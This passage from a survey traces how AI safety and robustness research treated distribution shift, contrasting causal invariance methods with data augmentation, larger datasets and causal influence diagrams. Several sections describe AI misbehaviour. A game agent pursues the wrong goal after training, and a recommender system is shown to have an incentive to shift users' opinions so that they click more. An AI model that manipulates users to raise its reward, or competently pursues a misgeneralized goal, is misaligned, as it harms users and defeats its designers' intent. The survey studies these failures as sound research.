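Kostin and colleagues tested their procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with lamps, polarizing filters and sensors whose causal structure is known. They trained on three environments with 10,000 measurements each and used a strong, unseen intervention as the target. The rule fitted to the pooled sources had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few target examples, and with more it beat simply choosing the best-scoring candidate.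 They set two of its constants by a rule of thumb that need not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because this worked best in practice.

A second test predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. Many unmeasured variables affect these genes, and invariant causal prediction rejected every set of inputs. The candidates given to the procedure were therefore all 512 subsets of the nine genes, so the experiment used no causal knowledge and cannot show whether such knowledge helps.

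## Distribution shift in robustness and safety research, 2016–2026

Researchers working to prevent AI accidents, like the developers of invariance methods, want predictors that keep working in untested conditions. They described this problem in 2016, three years before IRM appeared, but made little use of causal invariance. Most robustness research measured how well networks recognize altered or unfamiliar images, then raised the scores by training on artificially varied images and more data. Causal ideas entered safety research mainly through the study of agents, which choose actions as well as make predictions.

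### The 2016 agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. One of the five is robustness to distributional change. For example, a cleaning robot that has learned to clean factory floors with harsh materials could cause a lot of harm by using them in an office, and a robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap.

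"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that a model in a new environment should perform well most of the time and signal when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy speech and often reports high confidence in its mistakes.

Amodei and colleagues first considered covariate shift. They noted that reweighting the training examples gives very unreliable estimates when the two distributions are far apart. They also objected that the assumption is strong and cannot be tested without labels from the new environment, so a system that depends on it could fail silently. They thought other assumptions, such as label shift, were easier to test but more fragile when the model of the data is wrong.

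The phrase "causal identification" occurs once in this discussion, in the heading of a paragraph on partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of a distribution and few or none about the rest. The paragraph itself does not explain the phrase. Its example is a regression

y = w · x + v, with E[v|x] = 0

where w can be estimated without knowing the shape of the noise and remains the best set of weights if the distribution of x changes. The two hospitals show what this leaves out. In hospital A the weights (1/2, 1/2) on exposure and device reading satisfy the condition, and in hospital B the weights (4/5, 1/5) do. The condition holds in each hospital, so it can't show whether the weights will be the same in the next one. For that an investigator needs causal knowledge or a comparison between hospitals.

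"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) credited econometrics with most of the tools for partially specified models, including instrumental variables, and considered them underdeveloped in machine learning. It left open whether such models could do more than handle simple situations or make cautious predictions.

Another of their suggestions was to estimate a model's error in a new environment without any labels, by assuming that certain errors are independent. Suppose that three classifiers answer a yes-or-no question, that each is equally accurate on both answers, and that they make their mistakes independently. In a new environment the first agrees with the second on 74% of cases and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%. If p_i is the accuracy of classifier i and a_i = 2p_i − 1, two classifiers agree with probability (1 + a_i a_j)/2. The products are therefore 0.48,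 0.32 and 0.24, so

a_1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

If the classifiers do better than chance, a_1 is 0.8, which means the first classifier is right 90% of the time, and we can calculate this without any labelled cases. But if all three rely on the same spurious correlation, they make the same mistakes and their agreement makes them appear accurate, so the method fails in the situation that invariance methods are designed for.

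Amodei and colleagues came closest to the causal approach in a passage on counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would have happened if the world had been different. They described distributional shift as a type of counterfactual, and cited an overview by Pearl and a paper on causal discovery by Peters and others. They did not cite work on transportability or on invariant causal prediction, which had come out the year before. For learning from several environments, they proposed training on all of them and hoping that a model that works on many also works on a new one, as one member of the group had found with speech recognizers. The experiments they suggested for distributional shift mainly involved speech systems that give reliable confidence estimates on noisy or accented speech.

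### Corruption benchmarks and augmentation

Robustness researchers soon had a convenient standard test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated snow and fog, and compression. Researchers train a network on other images, without these corruptions, and compute for each corruption c

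CE_c = (network's error, summed over the five levels) / (AlexNet's error, summed over the five levels)

AlexNet, a network from 2012, therefore scores 100%. The average over the 15 corruptions was 76.7% for ResNet-50, and lower is better.

Most of that progress came from better recognition of clean photographs, where error fell from AlexNet's 43.5% to ResNet-50's 23.9%. Suppose some corruption raises AlexNet's error to 80% and ResNet-50's to 60.4%. ResNet-50's corruption error, the ratio of the two, is then 75.5%, although both networks' errors rose by 36.5 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced a second measure based on the increase in error, and found that this relative robustness changed negligibly from AlexNet to ResNet.

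Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, became a common way to improve such scores. AugMix, which Hendrycks and others published in 2020, applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours. It also penalizes a network whose predictions differ between a photograph and its altered copies. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen had used a similar penalty on photographs of the same object, but someone had to know which photographs belonged together. AugMix does not need this information because it generates the copies itself.

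Augmentation depends on a causal judgement that the alteration does not change what the picture shows. Someone who can make such a judgement may not need data from several environments. Suppose the developers of a severity predictor have data only from hospital A, but know that devices elsewhere may be worse. They duplicate their records and add noise of variance 99 to the device readings in the copies. The device's noise variance is then 1 in half the records and 100 in the other half, an average of 50.5, and ordinary least squares gives the reading a weight of 1/51.5, about 0.02. This rule's error is 0.96 in hospital A and 1.00 in hospital C, where the best rule for A has an error of 25.25. Ordinary training on data from one hospital produces nearly the invariant rule because the developers already knew which mechanism might change.

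### Natural shifts and effective robustness

Corruptions are artificial, and it was unclear whether progress on them would carry over to natural shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Its natural shifts used unmodified images, such as those from a repeat of the original ImageNet data collection, photographs of objects in unusual scenes, and successive video frames.

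They argued that accuracy on a shifted test set is a misleading measure of robustness, because a model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on the shifted ones too. They fitted a curve β to the standard models, which gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted set from the accuracy on the standard one. The effective robustness of a model f is the difference

ρ(f) = acc_2(f) − β(acc_1(f))

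where acc_1 is its accuracy on the standard set and acc_2 its accuracy on the shifted set. Suppose that standard models with 76% accuracy usually reach 63% on the shifted set, and those with 80% reach 68%. A new training method that takes a network from 76% and 63% to 80% and 68% has improved it but has added no effective robustness.

By this measure, most robustness methods helped little or not at all on natural shifts. Effective robustness on the repeated ImageNet test set had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness under corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness under adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to fool a network. Adversarially trained models did better than expected on video frames, by 6.7 points on average in one data set, but they had lost so much accuracy overall that they still did worse there than ordinary networks.

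Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and its gains on the replicated ImageNet test set were small. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5, and a network trained on 300 million images showed no gain. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness on real data would probably require new algorithms.

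In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed the claim that artificial variation does not help with natural shifts. They collected 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including drawings, sculptures and toys. They also introduced DeepAugment, which passes photographs through an image-processing network and randomly disturbs its internal calculations to produce distorted but recognizable pictures. The table gives error rates in percent for networks trained on photographs.

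| Network and training | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Pretrained on about ten times more labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8 | 58.7 |

Combining both kinds of augmentation gave a large improvement of more than ten points, and Taori and colleagues themselves measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the combination on these images. The teams disagreed mostly because they had examined different shifts. Augmentation that distorts textures helps on pictures with unfamiliar textures.

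Data augmentation did little to help classifiers recognise shop fronts in a new country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on Street View pictures of businesses in the United States, Mexico and Canada, all taken in 2019 with a new type of camera. A ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of similar pictures, 28.6% of those from an older camera, and 56.7% of those from France, where the buildings look different. AugMix lowered the error on French pictures only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%, since simple image operations cannot reproduce such differences between buildings. Across all their data sets, no method helped with every shift.

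These pictures were labeled with country, year and camera, the information that invariance methods need. The researchers held all three attributes fixed in the training set and varied one at a time in the test sets. This makes it easy to see which change hurts performance, but it leaves only one training environment, so IRM would have reduced to ordinary training. Dividing the same pictures into several training environments could have tested IRM.

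### Larger and more varied training data

*The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures cut one large network's error on artistic renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram has many such renditions, which ImageNet's collectors had deliberately excluded from their dataset, so the network may have improved only because it had seen similar images in pretraining.

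OpenAI's CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier models on many natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness to its training data. It also notes that changing the size of an ordinary image classifier's training set, but not its distribution, does not alter effective robustness. Taori and colleagues had observed this when they trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the same curve.

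A causal account fits this finding well. More data from hospital A only makes the estimate of the device reading's weight, 1/2, more precise. Equal amounts of data from A and C reduce the weight to 1/51.5, the same value that adding artificial noise gives, because the reading's relation to severity differs so much between the two hospitals. Varied data can therefore weaken a spurious correlation even though ordinary training ignores the source of each example. It can also help simply by including examples from the target distribution, as Instagram data may have done for renditions.

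### The 2021 agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the 2016 agenda, with Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman contributing to both. The new list has four parts: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the safety of the institutions and computer systems around a model. The robustness part covers adversaries and rare, extreme events, such as the 2010 stock market crash, in which automated trading systems wiped out a trillion dollars of value within minutes.

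They recommend harder benchmarks, unusual sources of data, augmentation, simulated data and systems that adapt after deployment. They name no causal method. Their closest suggestion, in the part on monitoring, is that detectors of unusual inputs could help locate the origin of an anomaly. They also call for interactive tests in which a model's outputs change its environment, which a fixed set of test images cannot represent.

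### Reasons for the choice

Robustness and safety researchers gave some of their reasons for not using causal or invariance-based methods. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues thought that counterfactual methods needed much more work before they could handle high-dimensional problems. Taori and colleagues noted that their collection contained no domain generalization algorithms, and compared their own results with DomainBed's finding that ordinary training did as well as such algorithms or better. They left out distributionally robust optimization because they knew of no ImageNet models already trained that way. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes the amount of data and the number of parameters as the main influences on many systems' performance, and therefore recommends new data. None of these researchers reported trying an invariance method and rejecting it.

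Other explanations have to be inferred from how the research was done. ImageNet doesn't record which environment each image came from, so IRM has no environments to compare. Researchers can run a corruption benchmark on any trained network, which is how Taori's team could include 204 of them. An invariance method requires new training on data divided by environment, and a penalty weight that is hard to choose. Augmentation took little extra work and could encode whatever developers already knew to be irrelevant. Invariance methods also had little time to win supporters before the DomainBed results came out, about a year after IRM.

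The lack of causal variables in pixels and words is a less convincing explanation. It applies to invariant causal prediction and selection diagrams, but robustness researchers also did not adopt IRM, which was designed to learn its own features.

The shifts that most concern safety researchers may be the hardest for invariance-based learning to handle. A once-in-a-century event or a new kind of attack may differ from the training environments in ways that those environments do not differ from one another, and IRM's guarantee does not cover such differences. Better detection of unfamiliar inputs is useful in these cases, whereas a relation that was stable across the training environments may not hold.

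The best argument for data and augmentation is that they lowered error on renditions by 10 to 33 points, while IRM and risk extrapolation had lower average accuracy than ordinary training on DomainBed. Data and augmentation also did not require anyone to specify environments or draw a causal graph.

Defenders of causal methods can reply that corruptions and renditions are diversity shifts, on which a network can score well while still relying on correlations that might reverse. The pneumonia model illustrates their concern. More records from hospitals that send asthma patients to intensive care would only have confirmed that these patients seldom die, and no routine distortion of the records would have shown what happens to those sent home. Recognizing the problem required knowing that intensive care was the reason for their low risk.

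### Causal confusion and misdirected goals

Such failures are easier to produce when a model acts on the world. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) describes one. A system that learns to drive by imitating recorded drivers may see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking for a while, so the light predicts the next action well. Suppose the light matches the driver's action in 97% of frames, and the presence of an obstacle matches it in 90%. A network trained to copy the driver will rely on the light. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network may never start braking.

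The brake light resembles the device reading in the hospital example, since both are effects that predict well in the training data. Here the system causes the shift itself, because taking over from the human driver changes its inputs even without a move to a new hospital or country. Giving the imitator more information can therefore make it drive worse.

De Haan and colleagues first trained a network that could imitate the expert from any chosen subset of the inputs. They then found the right subset by intervention, either by letting the network act and measuring its reward or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. The method does not require dividing the recorded data into environments, but it needs a safe place to try wrong policies, such as a simulator.

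Goal misgeneralization is a related failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun that always had a coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the end. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had called for research on such "competent errors", giving the example of a digital assistant that can book a flight by credit card but chooses the wrong destination.

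The reward came from the coin, not from reaching the end of the level, so the correlation between the reward and the end of the level was also spurious. An invariance penalty would not have helped, because the coin was at the end of every training level and comparing those levels could not separate the two. The animal's shape and the background can coincide in the same way in the example from Ahuja and colleagues. Only levels with the coin elsewhere could distinguish the coin from the end of the level. David Krueger, who led the work on risk extrapolation, was also one of the CoinRun researchers.

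### Causal influence diagrams

Safety researchers have also used causal graphs to analyse what an agent has reason to do. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph whose nodes are ordinary variables, decisions or utilities. The agent chooses a rule for making each decision from the variables it observes, and tries to maximize expected utility. Ordinary prediction is a simple case where the decision is the predicted label and the utility is the negative of the loss.

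In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues used these diagrams to determine from the graph alone which variables an agent could gain by controlling. In one of their examples, a recommender system chooses which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the diagram contains the path

posts → opinions → clicks

and the system may gain by making its users' opinions more predictable. Its designers can remove this incentive by replacing actual clicks with a prediction of the clicks that the user's original opinions would have produced. The path through changed opinions then no longer leads to the utility.

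The graph is easier to justify here than in a hospital, because designers know which quantities they put in the objective. The remaining arrows, such as the one from posts to opinions, still need evidence. The analysis addresses a danger other than distribution shift, since an agent may have a harmful incentive even in its training environment.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), both at Google DeepMind, used the same diagrams to prove a result about distribution shift in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Transportability theory determines what causal knowledge a learner needs if all its assumptions are about causal structure. Deep networks have other useful biases, such as a preference for simple functions, and Richens and Everitt asked whether these could be enough to adapt without causal knowledge.

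"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about an agent that makes one decision in many altered versions of its environment. Each version is produced by local interventions or random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value without reference to any other variable, for instance by fixing it or shifting it. If the agent acts optimally under every such mixture, then for almost all environments an observer can reconstruct from its policies the causal graph and joint probability distribution of all the variables that affect the utility.

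A small example follows the method of the proof. Let X and Y be yes-or-no variables, written 1 and 0. The agent has to guess Y without seeing X, and gets a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Suppose that X causes Y, with P(Y = 1) equal to 0.9 if X is 1 and 0.2 if X is 0. An observer tells the agent that X will be set to 1 with probability q, and that otherwise Y will be set to 0. The probability that Y is 1 is 0.9q, so an optimal agent changes its guess from 0 to 1 when q passes 0.556. From this switching point alone the observer can calculate

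P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5/0.556 = 0.9

If the experiment sets X to 0 instead, the probability is 0.2q and the agent never changes its guess. The observer can infer that X affects Y. If Y caused X and Y were 1 in 55% of cases, setting X to either value would not affect Y, and the agent would switch at q = 0.909 in both cases. Data on X and Y alone could not distinguish the two directions.

The agent does not have to be optimal. Regret is the utility an agent loses compared with the best policy for the same environment. In the example, an agent with regret of up to 0.05 may switch anywhere between q = 0.528 and q = 0.583, so the observer's estimate lies between 0.86 and 0.95. With regret of up to 0.01, the estimate lies between 0.89 and 0.91. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. They also prove a converse, that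 an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. They tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect any variable on which the utility depends. This fits classification but excludes most problems in which an agent acts repeatedly on its surroundings. The theorem also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment's distribution, since otherwise there is nothing to adapt to. The shifts it covers do not include selection bias, new variables or changes of goal.

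The result matters to the causal side because it doesn't assume that the agent reasons causally. It also implies that a system can adapt to known covariate and label shifts only if its training has somehow determined the causal direction between inputs and labels. On this view, a learner that became robust through scaling alone would have acquired causal knowledge in the process.

There are several reasons to doubt that this applies to actual systems. The agent must do well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it never observes, and the proof covers the case where it knows which intervention has occurred. A network that performs well under a few dozen realistic shifts is far from meeting this condition. The agent has also "learned" a causal model only in the sense that an observer could work out the model from its decisions, so a long table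 listing the right policy for each shift would count even though it contains no graph.

The theorem does not support IRM either. The theorem's agent changes its policy from one environment to the next, while an invariant predictor uses the same rule in all of them. If the device's noise has variance s, the rule X1 has an error of 1 and the best rule has an error of s/(1 + s), so the regret of X1 is 1/(1 + s). That is 0.01 in hospital C but 0.5 in hospital A, where the device is good but X1 does not use it. Low regret in every hospital requires adjusting to each hospital's device, as marginal transfer learning tries to do.

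### Work in 2025 and 2026

*General agents contain world models* (2025) examines what capable agents must have learned to pursue goals over many steps, a case the 2024 theorem mostly excluded. It shows that an optimal agent that considers only the immediate outcome need not learn how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Comparing this work with the 2024 theorem suggests that adapting to new environments and pursuing new goals require different amounts of causal knowledge. The paper also proposes extracting world models from agents to debug their behaviour. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), on what robust decisions under uncertainty require, cites both the 2024 and 2025 papers.

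Methods for distribution shift and safety research have also come closer together. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) looks for concepts and methods the two fields can share. It cites later work on causal confusion, removing shortcuts with causally motivated training, and causal matching for domain generalization. It has more contact with causal methods than either the 2016 or the 2021 agenda had.

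*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), an analysis of possible catastrophes, still poses the problem in the older way. It takes its treatment of distributional change from Amodei and colleagues and defines the change as a difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in training and in use. It warns that the relation between inputs and labels may have changed even when the inputs look familiar. It also argues that a larger distributional difference does not necessarily mean a greater risk of catastrophe, because the outcome depends on which features change.

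The hospital example is consistent with this, since the error of the rule (X1 + X2)/2 stays the same however much the variance of exposure changes, but not when the device gets worse. The risk analysis does not use causal models, although a graph of the three variables is enough to show which of the two changes is dangerous.
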